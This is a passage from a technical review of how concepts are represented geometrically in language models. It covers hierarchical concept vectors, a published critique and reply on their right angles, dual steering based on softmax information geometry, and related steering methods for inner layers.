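A steering vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely relative to all other words, without changing causally separable concepts such as the language. Park and colleagues also require that the vector not change the relative probabilities of any two animal words, or of any two words that aren't animals. Without this condition, a vector that made animals more likely but also favoured "dog" over "owl" would qualify, even though it mixes "animal" with "mammal".

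The log-odds of "dog" over "owl" change by v·(g(dog) − g(owl)). This change has to be zero, so "dog" and "owl" have the same dot product with v, as does every other animal word. By the same argument, all the non-animal words share a single value. If we place the origin so that this value is 0 and scale v to length 1, then in this idealised picture every animal word has the same positive dot product b with v.

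A steering direction has no natural length, so Park and colleagues also use the number b to set one. They give the animal vector length b, so its tip is the point onto which every animal word projects. Fixing the lengths makes it meaningful to subtract one concept's vector from another's.

For example, suppose vectors have three coordinates and the vocabulary is "dog" at (2, 1, −4), "owl" at (2, −4, 1) and "car" at (0, 0, 0). The vectors in the first three rows below meet all the conditions.

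| Vector added | Change for "dog" | Change for "owl" | Change for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| mammal (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| bird (2, 0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| bird − mammal (0, −1, 1) | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| bird − animal (0, 0, 1) | −4 | 1 | 0 |

### Why a category is usually a simplex

Adding the difference bird − mammal moves probability from mammals to birds without changing the probability of "car", so it is the vector for the contrast mammal⇒bird. Park and colleagues represent a category with several members, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, as the polytope with one member's vector at each corner.

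This polytope is a simplex if the model can produce every possible mixture of probabilities over the members. With just mammal, bird and fish, for example, the model must be able to raise the probability of fish without changing the odds of mammal against bird. If the three vectors lay on a line, no movement along that line could do this. If they form a triangle, the model can do it by moving towards the fish corner, perpendicular to the opposite side. Each further member adds a dimension in the same way, so four members make a tetrahedron. In this theory, only the corners and the differences between them have a meaning, unlike in work on simplices whose points are themselves probabilities.

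### Why the step from "animal" to "bird" is a right angle

The last row of the table contains the argument. Adding bird − animal raises "owl", lowers "dog" and doesn't affect "car", so this vector represents a contrast among animals, between birds and the rest. The animal vector must not change any contrast among animals. Under the causal inner product, that means the two are perpendicular:

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

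The bird vector is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. By the same reasoning, plant⇒animal is perpendicular to mammal⇒bird, and successive steps down a hierarchy are perpendicular to each other. For example, the step from "organism" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird".

These results all assume that a model has vectors that each change one concept without changing any other. The right angles follow from that assumption, but the proof doesn't show that training produces such vectors. Park and colleagues expect real models to come close at best, with the dot products of animal words scattered around b and those of other words around 0.

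### Nearly a thousand concepts from WordNet

To estimate a concept's vector, they take the whitened vectors g of the words on its list and compute

u = Cov(g)⁻¹ mean(g), rescaled to length 1

v = (u · mean(g)) u

The covariance is computed over the concept's own words. Multiplying by its inverse suppresses the directions in which animal words differ from one another, which brings their dot products with u closer together. The second line sets the vector's length to the words' average projection. A plain average of the words is simpler, but the projections onto it vary more. Each list has far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so the covariance has no reliable inverse, and Park and colleagues use a regularised estimate and a pseudo-inverse.

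The lists came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. A concept's list contains all the words below it in this hierarchy, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. Park and colleagues kept concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents each one as a vector with 2,048 dimensions. They also ran the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

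The researchers estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for all other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the tokens' vectors, the held-out members also fell to about 0, so a concept's words have something in common that a random list lacks.

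Next they tested whether adding a contrast between two broad concepts changes a contrast lower in the hierarchy. The figures below are average changes in log-odds over all word pairs, with standard deviations, after adding a vector of length 1.

| Contrast added | Change in its own pairs | Lower contrast | Change in its pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
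| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Pushing from plants to animals barely changes the lower contrasts, such as mammals versus reptiles, on average, but it can change individual word pairs. A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds between two words by about 3.4, so the push can noticeably favour one mammal over one reptile. The vectors were also estimated from the full word lists, including the test words.

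### Do random words give the same geometry?

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, had few controls, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticized it for this. Golechha and his co-authors ran the original code on two new sets of words. One set grouped emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five meaningless categories of around a hundred words each, the first beginning "toaster", "penguin", "jelly". The nonsense categories formed simplices and produced the same apparent right angles as the animals. Joy words clustered around zero along the sadness direction, although one might expect them to have negative values, since joy is the opposite of sadness.

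The critics explain the right angles with an invented hierarchy. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular and equally long. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of its three tokens, then

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

for tokens of length 1. The right angle appears although the categories mean nothing. (The post itself uses the sum of the three tokens, for which this particular relation fails, but the length rule of Park and colleagues gives the average.) Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular, but in 2,048 dimensions even random vectors come close.

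A few points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form the vertices of a simplex, because three of them would lie on a line, or four in a plane, only by coincidence.

Park replied on the forum LessWrong, where the critics had posted their work. He agreed that the original experiments lacked enough baselines, but pointed out that the emotion plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' lists, its cosine similarity with sadness was 0.22. The cosine similarity between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. According to the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, Park's team also argued that joy and sadness needn't have opposite vectors, because some contexts make both words more likely. The critics still worried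 about what this would mean for steering from one to the other.

The plots are weak evidence for either side. One reader commented under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the mammal words had helped determine both the animal and mammal axes, so they were bound to score highly on both. The same is true of the words in nonsense categories.

Park and colleagues ran stronger tests in the revised paper. They measured the cosine similarity between each concept's vector and the difference between that vector and its child's, which should be zero. The values were close to zero for real parents but not for randomly chosen "parents". This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that everything is perpendicular to everything else, because the difference between two perpendicular concept vectors of equal length would have a cosine similarity of −0.71 with the starting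 vector.

Shuffling the word vectors was a harder test, but at first the shuffled vectors passed it as well as the real ones did, because the child's words are also on the parent's list. Suppose the parent has N words whose vectors are perpendicular to each other and have squared length d. The parent's average then has squared length d/N, and its dot product with the child's average is also d/N, whatever the words mean. The step from the parent's average to the child's is therefore perpendicular to the parent's average, as in the blegg example.

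Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. For random vectors, this raises the parent's squared length to d/(0.7N) but leaves its dot product with the child at about d/N, so the parent is no longer at a right angle to the difference between child and parent. If the child has half of the parent's words, the cosine similarity should be about −0.24. For the shuffled vectors it moved to around −0.2, while for the real ones it stayed near zero.

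So neither high dimension nor overlapping lists can fully explain the right angles, and whitening can't either, since the shuffled vectors were whitened too. Whitening is still necessary, because the real vectors also failed the test without it. Even for real words, some of the agreement follows from arithmetic. If a parent's list divides neatly among its children, the parent's average is a weighted average of theirs, so the children's deviations from a right angle must largely cancel out. But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that each child's deviation is close to zero.

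The case for the simplices is weaker. In his reply, Park doesn't dispute that random categories also form simplices, and says the contribution was to define vectors with lengths, from which polytopes follow. The informative prediction is that each category's words gather at its corner, but he acknowledges that they are somewhat dispersed in practice. One commenter who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. If this holds in general, the size of a simplex is more informative than the fact that one forms.

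### An explanation from word co-occurrence

The right angles, if they are real, may come from which words appear together in text, rather than exist because they help the model change one concept at a time. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive nearly the same geometry from the fact that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. For instance, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism".

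Their theory is about word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. These vectors come approximately from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together and P(i)P(j) is what it would be if they were independent. Nava and Wyart assume that M depends only on the number of steps between the two words in the hierarchy. In their data it falls roughly exponentially, to about 29% of its previous value with each step.

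In a symmetrical tree where every concept has two children, swapping the two branches below any concept leaves all the distances unchanged. The eigenvectors of M can therefore be chosen so that each one either depends only on depth or contrasts the two branches below a single concept. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading contrast for a larger branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a smaller one, so the broad divisions come first. In a tree of organisms, the first eigenvector has the same sign everywhere, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

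They tested this on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors matched the theory much better than they did with shuffled labels, both in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. The Gemma results were similar with and without whitening, so whitening did not create the pattern.

They then repeated Park and colleagues' right-angle test, including its separate 70% samples, on artificial vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The cosine similarities were again close to zero, but not exactly zero even without noise. The smallest possible case, a parent word with two child words, shows why. If the dot products are 1, 0.29 and 0.085 for words zero, one and two steps apart, and the parent concept is the average of all three word vectors, then the cosine similarity between the parent concept and the step from it to a child word is −0.044, an angle of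 92.5°.

A model could therefore have this geometry simply because its vectors reflect which words occur together. Nava and Wyart agree with Park and colleagues that the geometry is real and may be useful, but disagree about where it comes from. Nava and Wyart's explanation also predicts the order in which the divisions appear, which the right angles alone do not. But their proofs cover word2vec, not transformer training, and leave out words with several meanings. Small departures from 90° matter for steering because adding the animal vector then slightly changes the odds of birds relative to other animals.

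### Hierarchies in the middle layers

All of this concerns single tokens at the output layer, so it doesn't cover a name of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) introduces Linear Hierarchical Encoding, which extends an existing method to whole hierarchies. The existing method finds concept directions in the intermediate layers and already handles such names.

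Take a prompt that begins "Tokyo is part of" and continues with "Japan". The method records the hidden state at the last token of the child, "Tokyo", at an earlier layer, and the average hidden state over the parent's tokens at a later layer. It then approximates the model's computation between the two as

parent state ≈ W × child state + b

where W is the Jacobian averaged over many training examples. An approximate inverse of W carries the parent states back to the earlier layer. Averaging the results for all the children of Japan, and rescaling to length 1, gives a "part of Japan" vector that can be compared directly with the hidden states of place names. There is a separate W for each subject area and each level of the hierarchy.

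Sakata and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, using only relations that the models already knew. They tested W on branches that they had not used to fit it. For locations, they fitted W on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa. They measured how often the correct parent had the largest dot product with the child's hidden state, and whether steering could replace one parent with another. To change Paris's parent from France to Germany, they subtracted the France vector and added the Germany vector at the last token of "Paris" in every layer, and counted this as a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France".

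In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right parent 75% of the time and steered successfully 56% of the time. The rates were 55% and 35% for a linear classifier, even though its training data included some of the test data, and 40% and 16% for simple averages of the children's hidden states. Steering with random directions of the same length succeeded in 0.14% of cases. Steering counted as successful if the new parent scored higher than the old one, which is a fairly low standard. The new parent ranked first among all the answer choices in 31% of cases, up from 1% before steering.

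Identifying a concept's parent was often much easier than changing it. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time but steered them successfully only 12% of the time. For research topics, steering succeeded at most 19% of the time in each of the four models.

Each subject area used its own relatively small set of dimensions, but the arrangement within those dimensions was similar across areas. Changing only a direct parent sometimes changed the model's answers about higher levels to match, though how often varied by model and subject. These results show that middle layers contain information about hierarchies in a linear form, but they don't test whether the steps down a hierarchy are at right angles there.

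### Overlapping categories and concepts with many values

A tree gives each concept one parent, but real categories overlap, and WordNet lists some concepts under several parents, of which Park and colleagues used only one. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* handles overlap by defining concepts by their attributes instead of by lists of members. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and a word has the attribute if its projection onto the direction exceeds the threshold. Each attribute therefore picks out a half-space, and a concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap.

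Combining two concepts then becomes geometry. Their intersection, or meet, is the region that satisfies both sets of attributes, and their join is the smallest concept that includes both. Because real boundaries are blurred, the hypothesis also comes with a graded score for whether concept A falls under concept B. Let a(m) and b(m) be the average projections of A and B onto attribute m. The score is

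Σ φ(b(m)) σ(a(m)) / Σ φ(b(m))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). It is high when A has the attributes that are strong in B. Unlike cosine similarity, the score changes when A and B trade places, as it should, because every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird.

The theorem that such a lattice exists is weak evidence, much as with simplices, because any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, even a random table. A stronger test is whether the directions assign attributes correctly and recover the known hierarchy. The experiments test this for animals, plants, food, events and cognition in WordNet, and the reported results support the hypothesis. WordNet has no list of attributes, so GPT-4o supplied both the attributes and the answers used as ground truth.

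*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) assumes less about shape. It represents a concept with many values as an affine subspace, which is a flat region such as a line or plane that need not pass through the origin:

h = c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here c is a fixed offset, the v's are directions and the a's can be any numbers. A triangle of three categories lies in such a plane, and so does a circle. The method checks whether a recovered subspace covers all of the concept (recall) and nothing else (precision). To steer, it samples points from the subspace instead of moving along one direction, which gives varied outputs that all relate to the concept. Since the subspace has no corners, it doesn't show which point represents which value.

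## Steering at the output layer without moving unrelated words

The steering vector from the causal inner product preserves the odds within other word pairs, but words that belong to no pair can still gain or lose probability. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues propose dual steering, a way to move λ that aims to change one concept while otherwise disturbing the model's prediction as little as possible.

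### Two routes from "father" to "mother"

In the three-word model, the male-to-female direction (2, 0) is also a perfect probe, because the log-odds of "mother" over "father" are λ·(2, 0). Ordinary steering, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of the probe to λ. After "He is my", λ is (−1, 1). Adding the probe once moves it to (1, 1), while dual steering can move it to (1, 3).

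| λ | father | mother | friend | Share of "mother" in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), before steering | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 12% |
| (1, 1), ordinary steering | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 88% |
| (1, 3), dual steering | 11.8% | 87.6% | 0.6% | 88% |

Both methods give "mother" 88% of the pair's probability, so comparing only the pair would show no difference between them. But ordinary steering also raises "friend" from 0.6% to 24.5%, because "friend" lies further to the right than "mother". Dual steering moves λ up as well as to the right. The upward movement offsets the effect of the rightward movement on "friend", whose second coordinate is negative, and keeps its probability at 0.6%.

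### Measuring distance by the prediction

Two final states can be far apart and give almost the same prediction, or close together and give quite different ones. Park and colleagues therefore measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions,

KL(P‖P′) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/P′(y))

which is zero when P and P′ are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters.

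For a softmax, log P(y) = λ·γ(y) − A(λ), where A(λ) = log Z. Substituting this for both distributions gives

KL(P_λ‖P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ)

φ(λ) = Σ P_λ(y) γ(y)

The vector φ(λ) is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to their tokens at λ. It is also the gradient of A at λ, so the right-hand side is the height of A at λ′ minus the height at λ′ of the plane tangent to A at λ. Since A is convex, it never falls below that plane. This gap is a Bregman divergence. In the example, going from (−1, 1) to (1, 3) raises A by 2 and the tangent plane by 0.486, so the KL divergence is 1.514.

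Park and colleagues call φ the dual coordinate and λ the primal one. As long as A is strictly convex, each λ has its own φ, and both describe the same prediction. After "He is my", φ is (−0.745, 0.988). The second coordinate is 1 for "father" and "mother" and −1 for "friend", so the second coordinate of φ is always 1 − 2P(friend). Ordinary steering moves φ to (1.065, 0.511), while dual steering moves it in a straight line in the direction of the probe, to (0.769, 0.988).

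### Averaging two texts

The two sets of coordinates also give two ways to find a point halfway between two texts. Suppose "Paris" is 90% likely to follow one text, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 9%, and the figures for "Paris" and "Berlin" are swapped for the other text.

| Halfway point | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two λ's | 33.9% | 33.9% | 32.2% |
| Average of the two φ's | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.0% |

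Averaging the λ's averages the logits, which is the same as multiplying each word's two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling so that the results sum to 1. A word therefore needs a reasonable probability in both texts to remain likely, much like a logical AND. Averaging the φ's keeps words that are likely in either text, like an OR. Park and colleagues prove more generally that points on the straight line between two λ's minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences from the new prediction to the two old ones, and that points on the line between two φ's minimise the same sum with each divergence reversed.

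For three words in two dimensions, the second kind of average gives an exact mixture of the two predictions. With many more words than dimensions, a softmax usually can't produce the exact mixture, and the average φ gives the closest prediction the softmax can produce.

Both effects appear in real models. Averaging the λ's of a text that leads to "Paris" and one that leads to "Berlin" suppressed both cities and favoured words that fit either text, such as "the" and "called". MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to pictures, has the same mathematical form, with a caption in place of the text and pictures in place of the tokens. Averaging the λ's of "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either caption did.

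### A probe is the wrong kind of vector to add to λ

Yao and colleagues pointed out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object. When the model's coordinates change, a probe β changes as the γ's do, not as λ does. The dual coordinate φ is an average of γ's, so it changes as β does. The sum φ + tβ therefore means the same thing in every equivalent version of the model, whereas λ + tβ gives different predictions in different versions. Park and colleagues call the usual practice of adding β to λ a type mismatch.

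Steering can also be stated as an optimisation problem: of all the final states with a chosen probe reading, β·λ = c, find the one nearest to the starting point λ₀. If "nearest" means the shortest straight-line distance, the answer is λ₀ + tβ, which is ordinary steering. If it means the smallest KL(P₀‖P), where P₀ is the original prediction, the first part of Park and colleagues' theorem says that the answer λ̂, if there is one, satisfies

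φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

for some number t. The proof is short. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, no small movement that keeps the probe reading fixed can reduce the divergence, so this gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that is perpendicular to β. It must therefore be parallel to β.

### Separating the concept from everything else

The smallest change to the whole prediction isn't obviously the smallest change to the unrelated part. The second part of the theorem shows that they coincide if the prediction is concept-factorisable, which means that it splits into a choice of gender and a choice of everything else. With "uncle" and "aunt" added to the vocabulary, for example, it would require

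P(mother) = C(female) × Q(parent)

P(aunt) = C(female) × Q(parent's sibling)

P(friend) = Q(friend)

and the same for "father" and "uncle" with C(male). C is the distribution over the concept's two values, and Q is the off-target distribution, which steering should leave alone. The condition is strict. If "mother" has 12% of the father–mother pair's probability, "aunt" must have 12% of the uncle–aunt pair's.

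When it holds, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(P₀‖P) = m₀ KL(C₀‖C) + KL(Q₀‖Q)

where m₀ is the total probability of all the paired words before steering. Fixing the probe reading fixes C, and with it the first part, so whatever minimises the total also minimises the second part. With only one pair, the three-word model always meets the condition. Its total divergence is 1.514 + 0.251 = 1.765 for ordinary steering and 1.514 + 0 for dual steering.

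The theorem assumes that the factorisation holds at the starting point and at every final state with the chosen reading. It also assumes that the probe's reading fully determines the probability of the concept, so that any two final states with the same reading have the same C. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real predictions may not factorise, but point out that the two methods differ either way.

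The same split helps explain why ordinary steering affects unrelated words. Moving in a straight line through λ, as ordinary steering does, also minimises a KL divergence, but with the two predictions in the opposite order and a probe on φ instead of λ. The first part is then weighted by the paired words' total probability after steering. Steering can lower this weight by moving probability from the pairs to neutral words. In the example, the pair's total falls from 99.4% to 75.5%.

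### Following the path in small steps

Adding tβ to φ doesn't always give a point with a matching λ. Because φ is a weighted average of the unembedding vectors, it always lies inside the region they enclose, which in the example is the triangle with "father", "mother" and "friend" at its corners. Adding more than 0.876 times the probe (2, 0) would move φ outside the triangle, where it has no matching λ.

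Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps of λ. A small step Δλ changes φ by about Cov(γ|λ)Δλ, where Cov(γ|λ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the current probabilities. To move φ along the probe, they solve

Cov(γ|λ) Δλ = εβ

for a small ε, take the step, recompute the covariance and repeat. At the start of the example, the solution points 1.38 units up for every unit to the right. The slope falls along the way, so the path bends through about (0, 2.22) before it reaches (1, 3).

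This formula differs from the causal inner product's steering vector, v = Cov(γ)⁻¹u, only in its covariance. The older formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally and never changes. In the three-word model, it gives a straight path in the direction (1, 1). That path also passes through (1, 3), but the probability of "friend" rises to 0.9% on the way there and falls to 0.2% by (2, 4). Dual steering would keep it at 0.6% throughout.

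The equation often has no solution. If the model gives nearly all the probability to a handful of tokens, the covariance reflects only the differences among those tokens and is close to zero in every other direction. When only "father" and "uncle" are likely, for instance, the current prediction contains no variation in gender, and no small step of λ can move φ from male to female. Park and colleagues fix this by adding a small number α to the diagonal of the covariance matrix:

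(Cov(γ|λ) + αI) v = β

Each step then moves λ a fixed distance along v. If the covariance is zero in the direction of β, the solution is v = β/α, so the step is the same as in ordinary steering. Such steps spread the probability over more tokens, including female ones, until the covariance contains some variation in gender and the steps begin to follow the dual direction. Consistent with this, the measured steps in φ were poorly aligned with the probe at first, became better aligned, and then became less aligned again as φ approached the far edge of its region.

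The language model in their experiments has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so recomputing and inverting the full covariance matrix at every step would be very slow. They kept only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step, which barely changed the matrix. They also solved the equation with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors, and found that 20 iterations were enough.

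### Verbs, French words and pictures

For the language experiments, Park and colleagues tested four concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. Three were changes from a verb's base form to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and the fourth was the change from English to French. They built a list of more than 300 word pairs with Claude's help and took 10,000 passages of web text. For each concept, they kept the positions where the three most likely next tokens belonged to the same side of the concept and together had at least 70% of the probability. They used some of these positions to compute probes and others as starting points for steering.

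They computed each probe both as the difference between the two groups' average λ's and as the difference between their average φ's. They tried both versions with both steering methods. A run ended when the new value of the concept reached 99.99% of the pairs' total probability.

A low KL divergence can hide a change in which unrelated word ranks first, and a stable ranking can hide a large shift in probability, so they measured off-target change in three ways:

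- the total probability of all the paired words, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence KL(Q₀‖Q) between the off-target distributions before and after steering
- the change in 1/rank for each item in the off-target distribution, weighted by its original probability, so that a fall from first place to second counts for far more than a fall from 50th to 51st.

With the probe based on φ, both ordinary and dual steering reached the target concept, but at equal probabilities of that concept, dual steering caused less off-target change on all three measures, for both words and pictures. For example, one passage about what taxpayers pay ended in "to build and", and the likely next words were "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved their probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary steering moved much of it to unrelated words such as "to" along the way.

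The MetaCLIP-2 tests used photographs and computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with concepts such as carrot⇒broccoli and yellow⇒green. A picture of a cat with a bicycle pairs with a picture of a dog with a bicycle. A picture of both a cat and a dog has no partner, so it counts as neutral. When the researchers used ordinary steering to move the caption "a photo of one cat" towards "dog", the picture with both animals ranked first partway through.

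### When ordinary steering does well

Ordinary steering works well if the paired words keep roughly the same total probability throughout. This tends to happen when the pairs start with nearly all the probability and the steering vector raises the logits of paired words more than those of neutral ones. The three-word model fails the second condition because the steering vector raises the logit of "friend" more than that of "mother".

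The difference between average λ's often met these conditions. Even with ordinary steering, it kept the pairs' total nearly constant and the off-target KL divergence low for several concepts, though the ranking of unrelated words could still change considerably. This makes sense because a difference between two λ's is already the right kind of vector to add to a λ. In dual steering, Park and colleagues add that same difference to φ, where by their own argument it doesn't belong. The case for dual steering is therefore clearest for directions that come from φ or from the unembedding vectors, and weaker for the differences of means that most researchers already use.

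Both methods depend on a probe, and the theorem assumes that a given probe reading always means the same concept probability. Both kinds of probe separated the test texts well, but this assumption was false. At the same reading, states reached by dual steering usually had a lower probability of the target concept than natural texts did. A probe fitted to ordinary web text can become unreliable once steering moves λ to places that such text never reaches. Dual steering still caused less off-target change in these experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee this when its assumption fails.

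### From one word to a whole answer

All of these experiments look at a single prediction, but a steered chatbot writes many words, and each changed word alters the context for the next. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the same covariance to limit the damage over a whole answer. Their aim is to raise a score from an outside evaluator, such as a test of whether generated code works. They add a separate vector u to the final state at each position and adjust these vectors over several rounds of sampled answers to increase the score minus a penalty proportional to

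½ Σ uᵀFu

where F is the covariance Cov(γ|λ) at that position, averaged over answers from the unsteered model. The quantity uᵀFu is the variance of the logit changes across the words that the unsteered model might have chosen. A vector that raises all the plausible words' logits equally costs nothing, however long it is.

The penalty leaves out the effect of each changed word on later predictions. Entesari and colleagues prove that for answers of a fixed length, the resulting error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the steering vectors' size, so the penalty is accurate for gentle steering but may not be when steering is strong. They tested their method on human preference data and programming problems, using four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. It had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, and its answers were about as diverse and coherent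 as those from sampling many unsteered answers and keeping the best.

### The same geometry at inner layers

Most steering happens at inner layers, where the covariance is worse conditioned. Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, measured the covariance at these layers in small models with 516 dimensions. In standard transformers, its effective rank, roughly the number of directions with non-negligible variance, was only 8. Splitting the residual stream into separate streams raised the effective rank by up to 22. Training every layer to predict vocabulary tokens also helped, but less. Kerce also found that steering at a layer worked better when the primal and dual versions of a concept direction were more closely aligned, with a threshold at a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

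The covariance gives the cost of moving λ, but a push at an inner layer has to pass through the remaining layers before it reaches λ. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, build those layers into the formula. If J is the Jacobian from the hidden state h to λ, a small push δh moves λ by about Jδh, so

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀCov(γ|λ)J

The probe must also be mapped back to the inner layer, where it becomes q = Jᵀβ. For a small change in the probe reading, the smallest push that produces it, as measured by G, is proportional to G⁻¹q. If G has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse is used instead. At the last layer, J is the identity matrix and this push is a step of dual steering. This method computes its geometry from the model's weights, unlike methods that fit a curve to a sample of hidden states.

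How much the correction can help depends on how unequal G's eigenvalues are. If the largest is 100 times the smallest, an uncorrected push along q can cause up to about 25 times the minimum disturbance. The correction doesn't help if q lies along a single eigenvector. In GPT-2 small, G's eigenvalues are extremely unequal, and its effective rank was about 2% of the 768 dimensions at layer 3 and 17% at layer 11.

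Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on the three verb concepts in GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's at the same target probability. For the two larger models, the table covers only early and middle layers.

| Alternative | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means over many examples | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
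| Difference from a single pair of prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack's procedure with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack beat the difference of means in about 70% of cases. Each ratio includes only cases in which both methods reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of targets, depending on the layer, while the version without G reached 23% to 36%. FishBack's advantage over the alternatives mostly disappeared about three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, but in GPT-2 small it persisted even at layer 11.

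The experiments also don't test the theorem's optimal direction, G⁻¹q. That direction can be almost perpendicular to q, in which case changing the concept takes an impractically large push. Wang and colleagues therefore fixed the share of each step that goes along q and used G only to choose the rest. For the larger models, they also computed J once and reused it for all 30 steps. The results still support correcting the direction with G.

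A further test applied the output layer's covariance at inner layers without the Jacobian. In the two larger models this barely turned the push away from q, so the result was close to ordinary steering. In GPT-2 small it did turn the push, but ordinary steering caused less off-target change at three of the four layers. FishBack did better than this shortcut in GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B, while the evidence for Llama-3-8B was inconclusive. The gap tended to widen towards the output, even though the Jacobian has fewer layers to account for there, and Wang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

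Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, used the same matrix G to predict, before steering, how many times more off-target change an uncorrected push would cause than a corrected one. Across 3,515 measurements on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the measured ratio was typically 0.967 times the predicted one. The benefit of correction was largest at early and middle layers and shrank towards the output, broadly as in FishBack's larger models. The predictions were less accurate for stronger pushes, and at the largest of three strengths the measured ratio fell to about 0.76 times the predicted one.

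Solving for a new direction in every text takes a lot of computation, so Picozzi also tested a single reusable push. He computed it from four prompts, with G averaged over four other prompts whose predictions he wanted to protect, and then added it to eight new prompts without recalculating it. In four models, it made answers to the new prompts more truthful or less sycophantic on average at every strength he tried. It also changed predictions on the protected prompts about three to six times less than an uncorrected push with the same effect on the original four prompts.

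## How a concept's direction changes from layer to layer

To steer at an inner layer, a researcher needs a direction for that layer, and a concept's direction at layer 10 can differ greatly from its direction at layer 20. Because each layer adds Fᵢ(hᵢ) to the hidden state, the difference of means v changes by

vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + (mean Fᵢ with the concept − mean Fᵢ without it)

The direction turns whenever a layer writes something that depends on the concept and isn't parallel to v. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the next few layers add (0, 3) to it. The new difference is (1, 3), and its cosine similarity with v is 0.32. The original component is unchanged, but the new one is three times as long. A large turn therefore doesn't prove that later layers erased the earlier encoding.

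### Segments and settled directions

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and urgency, through 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had about 250 pairs of passages written by language models, one expressing the concept and the other covering the same topic without it. At every layer, Henry took the hidden states at the last token, computed the difference of means v, and rescaled it to length 1 to get u, the concept's direction at that layer.

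A separation score measures how far apart the two groups of hidden states are, relative to their spread:

S = ‖v‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

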